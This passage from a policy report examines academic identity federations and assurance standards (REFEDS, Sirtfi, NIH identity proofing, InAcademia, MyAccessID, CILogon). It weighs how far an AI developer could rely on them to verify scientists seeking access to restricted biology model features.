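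Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity, helps organisations respond when an account is stolen. An organisation that adopts it declares that it patches its systems, has a security contact, keeps logs that can help trace an incident and will cooperate with other members. If questions about toxins began coming from the postdoc's account at three in the morning, the developer would know whom to contact. The university could then lock the account to keep the thief from starting new sessions at any site that relies on it.

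Organisations declare their own compliance with Sirtfi, and most haven't done so. Kremers and colleagues counted 1,418 identity providers with Sirtfi at the end of 2025, about 23% of the total. Adoption seems to vary a lot by federation. In a list of 37 newly registered servers that eduGAIN published around early 2024, all nine from InCommon had declared Sirtfi, but only one of the other 28 had.

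A published contact doesn't guarantee an answer either. In late November 2025, eduGAIN's security team wrote to the security contacts of 61 federations and included a simple sum to check that a human replied. Vaghetti reports that 59% responded within the week or so allowed, nearly all of them within a day. This was the lowest response rate so far. The test covered only the federations' own contacts, so it doesn't show how quickly a university would respond.

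The other standard, the REFEDS multi-factor authentication profile, lets a site request a login with two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The university's server confirms in the assertion that the user logged in this way, and the site can refuse entry without that confirmation. American universities have other reasons to support strong logins, since InCommon notes that the National Science Foundation, a major research funder, made an announcement on multi-factor authentication in October 2024.

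A developer should probably require this confirmation for any restricted biology feature. But the profile doesn't distinguish between a texted code, which a convincing fake website can capture, and a security key, which resists such tricks. It also doesn't help when the postdoc willingly approves a login for a friend.

### Who is left out

eduGAIN covers a large part of the academic world, but unevenly. In January 2025 its records listed ten candidate federations waiting to join. Those of Burkina Faso, Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania and Togo became members during the year, while those of Costa Rica, Indonesia, Lebanon, Mozambique and Tajikistan did not. GÉANT's *eduGAIN*, an article marking the service's fifteenth year, puts the total in 2026 at 84 federations.

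A country can be a member without all its universities taking part. In January 2025, the larger of China's two federations supplied 685 identity providers and Brazil's supplied 300, but Colombia's and Algeria's supplied two each. A low number can understate participation, because some federations route many institutions through one server. Still, a biologist in Bogotá could easily find that her university isn't on the list.

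Politics also affects coverage. eduGAIN removed its two Russian federations, RUNNET AAI and FEDURUS, on 20 January 2023 at the request of its executive committee. Researchers who used them to log in to foreign services could no longer do so, whatever they were working on. Federations in China, Iran and Belarus were still members in January 2025. An American developer subject to export controls couldn't assume it may serve someone because their federation belongs to eduGAIN, and would need its own rules for each country.

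Scientists at companies are mostly outside the system, even though drug companies do much legitimate work with pathogens. The 17 new identity providers on the early-2024 list belonged to universities, colleges, research institutes and a public research funder. None belonged to a drug company or a hospital. The companies on the list had registered services for universities to use, such as software for managing student housing.

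Hospital staff may not always be able to log in through an affiliated university. Stanford University's *Glossary of SAML Related Terms* lists separate identity providers for the university and for SHC and SCH, apparently its adult and children's hospitals. A doctor who does research at such a hospital may therefore need both a university and a hospital account.

Independent scientists have no employer to log in through. CTSC's *Federated Identity Management for Research Organizations*, a set of training slides, sent participants who couldn't find their organisation to two providers of free accounts. One provider required a second factor, so its accounts might be better protected than some university ones. But the free accounts don't show where a person works. A login can therefore arrive through the academic system without coming from a university, so a developer has to check which organisation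 sent the assertion and what affiliation it contains.

### Campus logins that AI companies already accept

OpenAI and Anthropic already accept university logins for the products they sell to campuses. University of Illinois users sign in to ChatGPT Edu through the university's login page, including its two-factor step. University of Idaho employees must join an approved group before they can sign in to Claude with their university accounts, according to the university's *How to sign-in to Anthropic Claude AI?*.

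These connections use much of the same technology as InCommon but don't depend on its list of members, because each university sets up its own link with the AI company. Under OpenAI's instructions, an administrator proves control of the university's internet domain by adding a code to the domain's public records, then exchanges server details with OpenAI. Anthropic also requires domain verification and allows one identity provider per organisation. This works well enough for a university that already has a contract with the company, but it doesn't help scientists at universities without one.

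The university also sends OpenAI less information than it would under Personalized Access. OpenAI requires an email address, treats first and last names as optional, and doesn't list affiliation among the attributes to send. The university must sign the assertion but can't encrypt it, since OpenAI doesn't decrypt assertions. OpenAI leaves multi-factor login to the university's settings. Administrators can let people from outside the university's domain sign in another way, so an account in a university's workspace doesn't prove that its holder logged in through the university.

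Idaho's approved group is more promising than the attributes. The university's procurement staff decide who belongs to it, and only members get access. A university could use the same method for a biology model, with its biosafety office in charge of the group. The developer would learn only that the university had approved the person, but that would be more informative than the attribute "staff" if the office first checked people's training and projects. OpenAI or Anthropic could ask for this today without a new standard.

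Connecting to the whole federation would take more work, partly because common commercial login software isn't built for it. Microsoft's *Introduction to multilateral federation solutions* says the company's Entra ID, which many universities use, doesn't natively support this kind of federation. Okta, another large supplier, says customers need an adapter to use its product with InCommon or eduGAIN. Shibboleth's *ChatGPT/OpenAI*, a guide for administrators of that widely used academic login software, says OpenAI uses Okta to handle logins. Administrators have to fetch the server details for their ChatGPT connection themselves, whereas a federation would supply them automatically.

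Anthropic has closer ties to the academic network Internet2, which it joined as an industry member in April 2025 (Internet2, 2025). On 3 December 2025, Internet2 began evaluating Claude for Education for NET+, a programme that vets cloud services for universities. Neither step makes Anthropic a member of the InCommon login federation or means that it accepts logins from InCommon's members in general.

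GÉANT already runs services that could save a developer some of this work. For example, InAcademia confirms users' academic affiliation for outside companies, and MyAccessID provides a common login for European computing centres and research facilities.

### The OpenID Federation pilot

The technical gap may narrow as universities replace SAML. GÉANT describes SAML as a legacy technology that is no longer being developed. Most newer websites use OpenID Connect, which does a similar job but has lacked a good way to establish trust among thousands of organisations that don't know one another.

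OpenID Federation lets a developer check a university's login server when it needs to, without first downloading one large list. Each organisation publishes a signed description of itself, and its federation signs a statement that the organisation belongs to it. A higher body, such as eduGAIN, signs a statement about the federation. A developer that trusts the higher body can follow these signatures down to the university's server.

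eduGAIN started a pilot at the end of July 2025. By the end of the year 12 of its members were taking part, including InCommon, and six had registered working servers. The standard has since become final, and on 13 February 2026 implementers from nine countries tested nine versions of the software against one another, as OpenID Foundation's *Nine countries prove OpenID Federation interoperability* (2026) reports. eduGAIN plans to run the new system alongside SAML, so universities can move gradually.

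The new standard also allows "trust marks", which are signed statements that an organisation has met some requirement. Participants in GÉANT's February 2026 meeting discussed marks for eduGAIN membership, for Sirtfi and for organisations whose authenticity a federation has verified. The last would be useful to an AI developer, which now has to look for that information in each federation's registration practice statement. But these marks would describe the university, so the developer would still depend on what the university chose to send about the postdoc.

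## The US health agency's demand for proven identities

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has told researchers that they must prove who they are if they use its most sensitive data. West and Lewis give January 2027 as the deadline. A researcher can meet the requirement through her university, but only if the university has checked her identity thoroughly and confirms this each time she logs in, using the eduPersonAssurance attribute. Many universities keep no record of which users they have checked.

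AI developers might want the same confirmation, but they have much less influence over universities than NIH does. *NIH Update August 2023* (Barton, 2023) reports that more than half of InCommon's members had active NIH researchers. If NIH struggles to get this confirmation, a developer is unlikely to get it faster.

### What NIH requires

The requirement covers NIH's controlled-access repositories, which hold sensitive data about research participants. NIH (2025) set out the rules in a notice on 24 September 2025. They apply to a repository if NIH supports it, it stores research data long term or provides access to them, and federal employees review each access request in advance. Jacobs (2026) reports in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* that NIH identified more than 40 such repositories. NIH designed the rules to keep foreign adversaries from misusing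 Americans' health data and to protect participants' privacy, not to find out whether a researcher might build a weapon.

NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) sets a target of identity proofing at NIST's IAL2, plus a two-factor login. Repositories must connect to NIH's central login and permissions service to enforce this. Until they do, they may accept IAL1 if they add another check. For example, staff can confirm that the researcher and her institution's signing official both have email addresses at the institution's domain, or ask for a PDF signed with the institution's digital certificate. They can also search for the researcher's papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

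An AI developer could easily copy these interim checks. But an email address mostly shows affiliation, and the name "J. Lee" on a paper could belong to any of a great many people.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. An early plan, described in Internet2's *InCommon Members Support NIH Security Measures*, was to introduce the higher levels of identity checking at the end of 2022. The 2025 notice gave repositories until 25 February 2026 to meet the new security standards, but by late April Jacobs gave the date as 1 April. The January 2027 date comes from Internet2's guidance to universities and doesn't appear in the notice. If that date holds, universities will have had four years longer than the early plan allowed.

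### Which logins NIH accepts

According to Internet2's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready*, a campus login must meet three conditions to open a controlled-access repository. The university must release the user information in the Research and Scholarship category, confirm a multi-factor login, and state that it has verified the user's identity to the "high" level of the REFEDS Assurance Framework. NIH's grants system requires only the first two, and PubMed accounts only the first.

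Researchers whose universities can't do this can use Login.gov, a US government login service, or ID.me, a commercial one, and in some places they may have to. Since 25 March 2026, users of AnVIL, a collection of genomic data, have had to link their NIH grants account to one of these two services. *RAS Integration for AnVIL Data* (Mullen, 2026) directs researchers without American documents to ID.me and doesn't offer a campus login as an alternative. The National Cancer Institute now also requires users of one of its data access systems to verify their identity. Yet in the same month, *From Ghost Students to Federal Requirements* (Lewis, 2026) assured universities that NIH would still accept campus logins that met the stronger requirements. A university could therefore meet those requirements and find that some repositories still make its researchers verify their identity elsewhere.

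Under NIH's *Registration Guidance (Login.Gov and ID.me)*, repository users need an email address from an institution, an employer or the government, so NIH doesn't treat a proven identity as proof of affiliation. Someone whose identity is linked to a personal Gmail address may be refused, even if another linked account has an acceptable address.

### The REFEDS Assurance Framework

The framework gives universities shared terms for describing how well they know a user. REFEDS (2023) published version 2.0 in December 2023. Kyle Lewis, who chaired the group that wrote it, says NIH wanted something that universities worldwide could use as a reasonable equivalent to the NIST levels.

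A university uses short codes in the eduPersonAssurance attribute to report separately whether an identifier belongs to one person, how the university checked that person's identity, and how up to date their affiliation is. The codes don't cover the strength of the login, so a site also needs the multi-factor profile to know that the person logging in is the one the university checked.

If a university marks an identifier as unique, it promises that the identifier belongs to one person, that it can contact that person, and that it will never give the identifier to anyone else. Some universities reuse usernames, and REFEDS has a code for those that may reassign one common type after a gap of at least a year. A developer that approved "jsmith" in 2025 could therefore end up serving a different J. Smith in 2027.

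For identity proofing, the framework has three levels. The table gives the main requirements.

| Step | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of identity | None | A valid, nationally recognised document, or a documented vouch | As for medium |
| Checking the evidence | None | It appears genuine | Check any security features, and confirm with a trusted source that the identity exists |
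| Matching it to the applicant | Check only that the applicant is a person | It reasonably appears to belong to the applicant | As for medium, with a photo or other biometric comparison if no member of staff takes part |
| Issuing a password or security key | By a route that should reach only the applicant | As for low | Directly into the applicant's possession |
| Records | Date, level, and later changes to login methods or contact details | Also which details the university validated | Also details that identify the person uniquely |

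A "low" identity is self-asserted, so the user may have typed any name. A "high" identity requires much more checking, especially confirmation from a trusted source. The source could be the body that issued the user's identity document, the records of a bank, school or utility company, or someone whose identity the university has already verified at the high level.

A university can also send a code called local-enterprise, which means it would trust the account with its own critical systems, such as those that handle spending or student records. This code is easier to provide because the university doesn't have to meet the detailed criteria in the table. But the code only shows a developer how much risk the university accepts for itself. A university bears the loss from a careless identity check on its finance system, but most of the harm from a misused biology model would fall on other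 people.

The freshness codes indicate that an affiliation matches the university's records as they stood within the past 31 days, or within the past working day. REFEDS counts from when the responsible office updates its records, so a code can be accurate even if that office is slow to record a departure, or if the university lets a former postdoc keep staff privileges for a semester. The codes cover only five of the eight affiliation values and exclude "affiliate", which a university might use for a visiting postdoc.

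REFEDS combines these codes into two bundles. Cappuccino, for lower-risk research, requires a unique identifier, medium proofing and an affiliation no more than 31 days out of date. Espresso is the same but requires high proofing. If the university sends none of the five affiliation values for a user, it can leave out the freshness code and still claim either bundle.

The framework's first version is still in use, so "high" does not always mean the same thing. That version relied on outside standards, and a site could not tell which one a university had followed. Universities that use the new definitions therefore have to send a version 2 code as well. Without that code, a site should assume the older definition.

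### How "high" compares with NIST level 2

NIH asks for IAL2 in its guidebook but accepts the REFEDS high level from universities. Barton explains that federal agencies have to enforce IAL2 for sensitive data, but that many accept "high" as a substitute. They do this partly because researchers outside the United States would struggle to meet a standard that relies on American documents.

The standards follow similar basic steps and differ mainly in how much evidence they demand. A postdoc with only a driving licence would not meet IAL2, but she could reach "high" if her supervisor, already proofed at that level, vouched for her identity directly to the university and the university checked the licence's security features.

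This flexibility helps foreign scholars whose records don't match anything in American databases. It also means a careless supervisor could help an impostor get verified, although the impostor would still need a document that passed inspection.

A university that buys a remote proofing service certified at IAL2 will automatically meet many of the requirements for "high", but a university that meets "high" won't necessarily meet the requirements for IAL2. Tracy (2025), in *IAM Online Speaker Spotlight*, interviewed Barton and Kyle Lewis, who wrote a comparison of the risks the two standards address. Their comparison used the previous revision of NIST's guidelines, whereas NIH's guidebook links to the current one. A developer could reasonably treat "high" as close to IAL2 but shouldn't record the two as identical.

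No outside auditor checks a university's claim to meet the high level. Barton and Lewis say universities assess themselves, and that InCommon members have signed an agreement that implies their claims must be true. InCommon used to run a separate Assurance Program but had closed it by May 2021, after the federal government ended its own related scheme. A developer who relies on a claim of "high" is therefore trusting the university to interpret the criteria correctly and its staff to follow the procedure every time.

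### Two postdocs at one university

Suppose Maria Okafor and Daniel Reyes are postdocs in the virology group. When Okafor started, a trained staff member examined her passport's security features, confirmed her identity with a trusted source and handed her a security key. Reyes joined while working abroad. He filled in a web form and confirmed his email address, but nobody looked at his documents.

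The university calls both of them "staff" and lets both use its spending system. When they log in, the university might send the codes in the table below, which omits the REFEDS web address at the start of each code.

| Code | Meaning | Okafor | Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| version/2 | The codes follow version 2.0 | Sent | Sent |
| ID/unique | The identifier belongs to one person | Sent | Sent |
| IAP/low | Self-asserted identity | Sent | Sent |
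| IAP/medium | Reasonably checked identity | Sent | Not sent |
| IAP/high | Well-checked identity | Sent | Not sent |
| IAP/local-enterprise | Good enough for the university's critical systems | Sent | Sent |
| ATP/ePA-1m | Affiliation matches records within 31 days | Sent | Sent |
| profile/cappuccino | The lower-risk bundle | Sent | Not sent |
| profile/espresso | The bundle for verified identities | Sent | Not sent |

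Okafor's list includes "low" and "medium" because REFEDS requires a university that claims a higher level to send the lower ones too. A developer's software therefore has to look for the highest code in the list, because if it stopped at "low" it would assign her too low a level.

If the developer looked only at name, email address and affiliation, the two postdocs' identities would seem equally well established. With the codes, it can see that "Daniel Reyes" may not be his real name. NIH could admit Okafor through her campus login, but would send Reyes to Login.gov or ID.me. The university could also fix the problem by properly verifying his identity, and "high" would then appear the next time he logged in.

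Stanford University already separates its users in this way, at lower levels. Its *eduPersonAssurance* explains that anyone with a valid university card gets "medium", because card issuers check government identity documents, and everyone else gets "low". Stanford was still discussing what it would take to reach "high" for some people, so neither group could use a campus login for NIH's repositories. Its published lists also lack the version 2 code, so a site should interpret even "medium" by the older definition.

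### Why a hiring check often doesn't count

It seems odd that universities find this difficult, since American employers must check new employees' documents to confirm that they may work in the country. West (2025), in *InCommon Survey Seeks Campus Input on Identity Verification Needs*, points out that hiring and student admissions often already include identity proofing.

A hiring check may still fall short of "high". For the right-to-work check, an employer judges whether the documents reasonably appear genuine and seem to belong to the new employee, which is close to the medium level. Even an experienced personnel officer might miss a good forgery this way. To reach "high", the university would also have to examine security features and confirm the identity with a trusted source.

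The university also has to connect the person it checked to the account. Many organisations email new staff a link to set up their account before they arrive. If Okafor's personnel office inspected her passport a week later, it would confirm her identity but might not know who had used the link. If someone later rang the help desk claiming to be Okafor and got her password reset after answering a few questions, the account would no longer qualify as "high", even if the original passport check was perfect. REFEDS requires the university to proof her identity again before replacing a lost login method, unless she can log in with another one that it has already tied to her.

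*Assurance in Action* (Lewis, Economou and Ziegler, 2022) describes how ICER Uganda, a research centre, successfully used its hiring process to verify identities. Personnel staff checked new employees and then took them in person to the IT desk, which created their accounts. The centre rated employees "high" if they were hired after it strengthened its hiring checks and "medium" if they were hired earlier. Earlier employees could move up if the personnel office checked them again. Some users at a remote site had never had an identity check, but the centre left them as they were because they needed only local access.

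That approach depends on knowing when each person joined and what the personnel office did at the time. A large university may have several offices that check identity, each with its own methods. *Solving Research and Education's Identity Proofing Puzzle Together* (Tracy, 2025) reports that personnel departments, registrars, card offices and alumni fundraisers work separately, so one office can't easily reuse another's check. At an InCommon meeting in October 2025, a participant from Harvard said that without a reliable legal name and birth date, staff can't tell whether a contractor already has another record in the system.

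### What universities told InCommon

InCommon surveyed American campuses about these problems in autumn 2025, using an online questionnaire designed to take less than ten minutes. The survey closed on 15 October. Internet2's *Beyond Authentication* (2025) lists the respondents as 40 IT leaders, 36 security leaders, 36 members of identity and access teams, 18 members of other IT teams, 17 security operations staff, two library staff and one admissions employee, which makes 150 people if nobody appears twice.

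| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Use government identity documents | About 90% |
| Looking at commercial proofing services | About 75% |
| Store whether a person has been proofed | About 32% |
| Don't store this | Nearly 47% |
| Target standard: NIST IAL2 | About 78% of those naming a target |
| Target standard: REFEDS high | About 55% of those naming a target |
| Interested in a service bought through Internet2 | About 73% |

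Almost everyone inspects documents, but only about a third record the result in their databases. The others may have checked a postdoc's passport properly in 2023 and still be unable to send "high" for her in 2026. They would have to find the paperwork, if it exists, or ask her to come in again.

The 78% figure is the share of respondents who were aiming for IAL2, not the share who had met it. Respondents could choose more than one target, so the figures for IAL2 and REFEDS high add up to more than 100%. Participation was also voluntary, and people worried about identity fraud were probably more likely to respond. The results are therefore good evidence of what interested campuses are struggling with, but weaker evidence about American universities as a whole.

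Internet2's roadmap lists the repositories that require "high" but doesn't include the number of universities that can send it today, which would be a more useful figure. Readiness outside the United States is no clearer. The Australian Access Federation was still developing its approval process for the new codes, and for 2025 it let universities send no assurance codes.

### A shared contract for identity checks

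Many campuses would like to buy identity proofing, but commercial suppliers often require customers to buy more checks than a single university needs. Internet2 therefore invited bids in January 2026, with a deadline of 17 February, to find one supplier for many universities. According to Internet2's *Identity Proofing Starts Here*, it chose Persona, and universities can now buy the service through Internet2. Anthropic also uses Persona to check some Claude users' documents.

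The contract could help universities reach "high" sooner, and remote checks would suit people like Reyes. Universities would still have to decide which office runs the checks, who has to take them and where to store the results. Internet2 also offers an eight-week course to help with this planning, but InCommon limits each group to 20 institutions, a small fraction of its federation's members.

The choice of supplier matters to AI developers too. If a university verifies Okafor's identity through Persona and Anthropic then does the same, the two results may look like independent confirmation, but a forged passport that passed Persona's check once could pass it again. The second check might still catch somebody who had taken over her account since the first.

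### What a developer with less influence could do

NIH can withhold data that researchers need, but it still had to keep other login routes open while universities prepared. An AI developer would find it harder to get universities to send "high", because if it refused to serve those that couldn't, many would probably choose a competitor or leave their scientists to use the public model.

The developer would do better to accept "high" where a university already sends it and run its own document check on everyone else. This would reuse work that universities did for NIH, so the extra cost should be small. The developer would still have to persuade universities to release the codes. Stanford, for example, sends them to Research and Scholarship services with the approval of the people responsible for the data, and other services have to apply.

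The scientists who first receive a "high" identity rating may not be the ones a developer most wants to identify. At the October meeting, a participant from Rochester Institute of Technology described starting with people whose identities the institution must verify under regulations and adding others later. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but NIH's requirement covers users of data about human research participants, and a virologist who studies viral proteins may never need those data. She could be a leading expert on her virus and still have a "low" rating because nobody had a reason to check her passport. A developer should do its own check when the "high" code is missing, and shouldn't count its absence against her.

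If the developer checks identity documents itself, it needs to link the result to the right university account. It could ask the virologist to start the document check while logged in through her campus, then compare the name on the document with the one the university sends. Someone would have to review mismatches, since universities may send preferred names. The developer would then have a checked identity from one source and a current affiliation from another, much as NIH does when it requires an institutional email address from people who use Login.gov.

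Researchers may use even a well-built campus login less than expected. Internet2's *An Update on the InCommon Community’s Readiness to Support NIH* examined how researchers at the 40 organisations with the most NIH funding logged in to the grants system. Internet2 concluded that campuses weren't getting the full benefit of the logins they had set up, and suggested that researchers might not know they could use them instead of Login.gov. A developer would need to make the campus option obvious on its login page, or it may pay to check the passports of people whose universities have already checked them.

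## Services that check affiliation for outside companies and computing centres

A developer can use an intermediary that already connects to thousands of universities instead of connecting to each one itself. The intermediary sends a scientist to her own university's login page and passes part of the university's reply to the developer. InAcademia does this for shops and other businesses that want to know whether a customer studies or works at a university. MyAccessID in Europe and CILogon in the United States do it for supercomputers and other research facilities, whose users need a lasting account.

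### How InAcademia answers yes or no

GÉANT launched InAcademia as a full service in February 2020. Suppose a developer used it to check Maria Okafor, the postdoc whose university had properly verified her identity. The developer's site would send InAcademia a query, such as whether she is faculty or staff. InAcademia would direct her to her university's login page and check the attributes the university returned against the query. It would then show her what it was about to disclose and, if she agreed, send the developer a yes or no. According to GÉANT, the check may fail if she withholds something the developer asked for.

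A company can check whether someone is a student, a faculty or staff member, or any member of the university. The check doesn't distinguish faculty from staff, so it is even less specific than the affiliation in an ordinary university login.

InAcademia never passes on a name or email address. In the more private of its two modes, the reply contains nothing that would let the company recognise a returning user. In the other, it includes a pseudonym that stays the same each time the user returns to that company but differs between companies. The reply can also include the country and internet domain of the user's university, if the university provides them. A guide from the University of Vienna calls InAcademia a "data firewall" because it requests as little as possible from universities and removes anything extra they send.

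This privacy makes it harder to trace someone suspected of misuse. Under the Pseudonymous Access label, the university sends the identifier. InAcademia instead creates its own pseudonym, which nobody is supposed to be able to trace back to the university's identifier. It doesn't store the contents of the exchange, and logs only which company asked and which university answered.

The developer's best option would probably be to give the university the exact time of the login and ask it to search its own records. This might well work, because InAcademia averaged only about 21 checks a minute across all its universities in its busiest month of 2025, so few people at any one university would have used it at the same moment. But the developer must have stored the time and, ideally, the university's domain, because a "yes" alone would be of little use to an investigator.

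### InAcademia's countries and customers

At the end of 2025, InAcademia was operating with 11 federations: Austria, Denmark (which also covers Iceland and Greenland), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Turkey. Greece and Norway had registered it but were waiting for a first customer, and Uganda was running a pilot. The list includes neither the United States nor Britain, which makes InAcademia much less useful to an American developer. The technology could work throughout eduGAIN, but Kremers and colleagues explain that GÉANT has to examine each country's tax rules and how its federation interprets the technical standards.

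At the end of 2025, InAcademia had eight paying customers and three not-for-profit customers that use it free. Its checks peaked at 957,000 in October, when the academic year had just begun and a new service had become popular with students. The Italian online newspaper Il Post and a second-hand marketplace for students joined as merchants during the year, but the marketplace has since stopped using InAcademia.

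GÉANT has not named any AI company as a customer of InAcademia, but its published lists are incomplete. An AI company could also be using InAcademia indirectly, without appearing on those lists, by buying student verification from a firm that is a customer. Slides by Coulouarn (2022) list one such firm, SheerID, as a customer in several countries. SheerID's clients at the time included Spotify and the software company Autodesk. An AI company using InAcademia this way would most likely be doing so to decide who gets a discount.

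Many businesses would prefer more data than InAcademia provides. Kremers and colleagues report that companies with their own eduGAIN connections are reluctant to switch to it because they feel they would be paying a fee for less information. The Italian federation, IDEM, has blocked SheerID, UNiDAYS and several similar services since 15 December 2025, after users complained and it found that the services were requesting more than confirmation of student status. IDEM told them to use InAcademia instead in its notice, *Filtraggio dei servizi di verifica dello status di studente*. An AI developer that wanted names for security reasons would have a better justification than a discount shop, but it would still have to convince federations.

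### A permanent identifier from MyAccessID

InAcademia and MyAccessID run on GÉANT's Core AAI (authentication and authorisation infrastructure) Platform, software that accepts logins from many sources and presents them to other sites in a uniform way. MyAccessID had almost 19,000 registered users at the end of 2025. Each user has an account, to which they can link several logins, and a permanent identifier that is the same at every connected service. If two AI developers used MyAccessID, one could therefore recognise a user the other had banned. InAcademia prevents this by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user.

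A user can have a permanent identifier even if nobody has checked their name. Under GÉANT's published specification, users enter their own names when they register with MyAccessID, which verifies only their email address. The service rates every identity as "low" on the REFEDS scale unless the university or other login provider reports "medium" or "high".

MyAccessID's information about affiliation can also be out of date. A user can appear as "faculty" or "member" only if she logs in through an organisation that sends this information, or if a designated person there enters it by hand. She can appear as an "affiliate" just by showing that she controls an email address at the organisation. MyAccessID asks users to renew these values every 12 months. If Okafor left her university in February and signed in with another linked login, she might still appear as faculty the following January.

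MyAccessID also attaches the REFEDS freshness codes for "within a month" and "within a day" to every account. Given the 12-month rule, these codes probably describe the user's status with MyAccessID itself. A developer could easily mistake them for evidence that the information about the user's university affiliation is no more than a day old.

MyAccessID does solve one practical problem, which is that many British universities send outside services only a meaningless identifier, or send different attributes in different cases. According to MyAccessID UK's *FAQ*, MyAccessID requires a usable minimum set of attributes and checks that none are missing. A service that connected directly to eduGAIN would have to handle this variation itself.

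### Users without a university login

Scientists at drug companies and small institutes can often register with MyAccessID in other ways. *MyAccessID account registration*, Puhuri's guide for users of the European supercomputer LUMI, describes two. One is eIDAS, the European Union's arrangement for using a national electronic identity in other countries. The other is eduID Sweden, where users can open an account with an email address. They can then verify their identity with a Swedish identity number, another European electronic identity or Freja eID, a commercial service that the guide recommends for people from most other countries.

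A company biologist who registers this way could have a better-verified identity than a professor whose university reports only "low". But her affiliation would be weaker, because an address on her company's domain would make her at most an "affiliate".

The alternatives aren't available everywhere. At a British workshop in December 2025, the organisers told computing centres that MyAccessID couldn't yet support industry users whose organisations had no login server. Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, has its own "Identity Provider of Last Resort" for people MyAccessID doesn't cover (Alam, Woods and colleagues, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, 2024).

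### Project approval at Europe's supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which funds Europe's shared supercomputers, uses MyAccessID for a platform that gives access to several of them. EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform to streamline access* (2026) announced the launch on 15 April. The platform serves businesses and public bodies as well as academics.

A research team first applies for a project through EuroHPC's review portal. According to Lanzanova's *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (2026), the details of accepted projects pass automatically to the platform and the supercomputers. The platform then invites users to join the project, and they register through MyAccessID. *EFP Account*, a guide from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, explains that users have to verify their identities with a passport. They must also use a two-factor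 login. They reach the supercomputers with short-lived certificates.

Under this arrangement, MyAccessID confirms who the user is, and the people running the computers decide what she may do. Even someone with a genuine passport and a professor's login needs an approved project to use the computers. CILogon's customers divide the work similarly. According to InCommon, the OSG Consortium, which shares computing capacity among researchers, left logins to the researchers' home institutions and concentrated on authorising them for projects.

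An AI developer could copy this order by approving a virology project first, then inviting its members and checking their passports. It couldn't rely on EuroHPC's approvals alone, because EuroHPC's reviewers allocate computing time and may never have considered whether it is safe for a powerful biology model to assist a project.

EuroHPC's passport check also goes further than LUMI's earlier approach, which relied on universities. Universities were asked to start sending assurance codes by December 2022, according to a letter published by DFN, the German research network. From March 2023, users who didn't meet the requirement would lose access unless they had their identity verified elsewhere. EuroHPC's newer platform apparently checks passports whatever the university sends. GÉANT's *MyAccessID* still lists identity verification and two-factor login as pilot options, so other services can't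 assume that MyAccessID users have passed this check.

### CILogon in the United States

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois runs CILogon, which has served research applications since 2010. It accepts logins from more than 5,000 organisations through InCommon and eduGAIN. People whose organisations aren't connected can use Google, GitHub, Microsoft or ORCID accounts instead. CILogon says that, as far as it knows, none of these four supports an assurance standard.

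CILogon guarantees only a stable identifier for the user. It can usually supply a name, email address and affiliation when the university releases them, though some universities release them for faculty but not for students. It also passes on assurance codes and confirmation of a two-factor login, but it has no list of the universities that provide these. It doesn't explicitly request two-factor logins because such requests cause errors at many universities, so a developer that required one would have to check for the confirmation and turn away users without it.

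The developer would also have to check which login each user had chosen. In sample replies published by CILogon, the reply for a user who logs in through a supercomputing centre includes a staff affiliation and confirms a two-factor login, while the reply for a Google user includes a name and a Gmail address. New users typically see ORCID as the default choice, so Okafor could accept it and send no university affiliation, even though her university is connected.

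CILogon stores the attributes it receives and replaces them only when a university sends a new value. If Okafor's university stopped sending an affiliation after she left, the old "staff" entry would stay in CILogon's database and might still reach the developer.

CILogon is free for academic research projects. In 2025 its two standard paid tiers cost $15,759 and $36,771 a year, which is little for an AI company. But CILogon also asks subscribers to join InCommon or their national federation, so a subscription mainly saves them technical work. Anyone who relies on CILogon without a service agreement does so at their own risk under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021).

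A public list of services that use CILogon includes no AI developers. The closest entry is Purdue GenAI Studio, which is named after a university. The list is far from complete, since about 2,000 applications were connected to the free tier in late 2024, according to slides by Koranda.

### What an AI developer could do with these services

The table shows what a developer would receive about Okafor from each service if she logged in through her university.

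| Information | InAcademia | MyAccessID | CILogon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Optional pseudonym, different for each company | Permanent, the same at every service | Stable |
| Name | Not sent | As she typed it | If her university sends it |
| Email address | Not sent | Verified by MyAccessID | If her university sends it |
| Affiliation | Yes or no to one question | Faculty, member or affiliate, renewed yearly | As her university describes it |
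| Identity assurance | Not sent | "Low", unless her login provider reports more | If her university sends it |

InAcademia would be the simplest to add to a website, because it uses OpenID Connect and leaves the company with very little personal data to protect. It would suit an academic discount. For example, Anthropic could use it in the countries it covers to confirm that the people a principal investigator adds to a Team plan belong to a university, though not that they work in her laboratory.

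The developer of a restricted biology model might check users' passports itself and confirm their affiliation through InAcademia. But it couldn't compare the name in the passport with the university's records, because InAcademia doesn't send the user's name. Someone with no connection to biology could show his own passport and have a friend at a university complete the login. CILogon would allow a comparison when the university sends a name. MyAccessID might not, because it sends the name the user typed.

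None of these services corrects a mistake in the university's own records, such as an account left active after a contract ends.

A developer might also have trouble qualifying for InAcademia. GÉANT's *Trust and identity for institutions and service providers* recommends it for student discounts and directs most other services to their national federations. SURF, the Dutch research network, has tested it for another purpose, to let researchers confirm their affiliation on their profiles on the social network Mastodon. The formal rules in GÉANT's *Eligibility Criteria* are broader than that recommendation, but they require a commercial customer to serve people in research and education, meet conditions on tax registration and be sponsored by the relevant federations.

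Those federations would keep some control afterwards. According to GÉANT's *InAcademia Constitution* (2021), the federations' representatives can object to a new customer or recommend suspending an existing one, and a federation can withdraw its support. GÉANT can end a contract with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend the service temporarily if it reasonably believes a customer's actions could damage its reputation or a federation's. If somebody misused a developer's biology model and the case became public, the developer could lose its affiliation checks while it was working out which other users to trust.

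MyAccessID would be harder for a private company to join, because GÉANT presents it as a service for research infrastructures. EuroHPC plans to add its AI Factories, which support start-ups and smaller businesses, to the platform. Some AI companies will then probably log in through MyAccessID to use the supercomputers, but that won't let them use it to check their own customers.

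## ORCID and the checks publishers build on it

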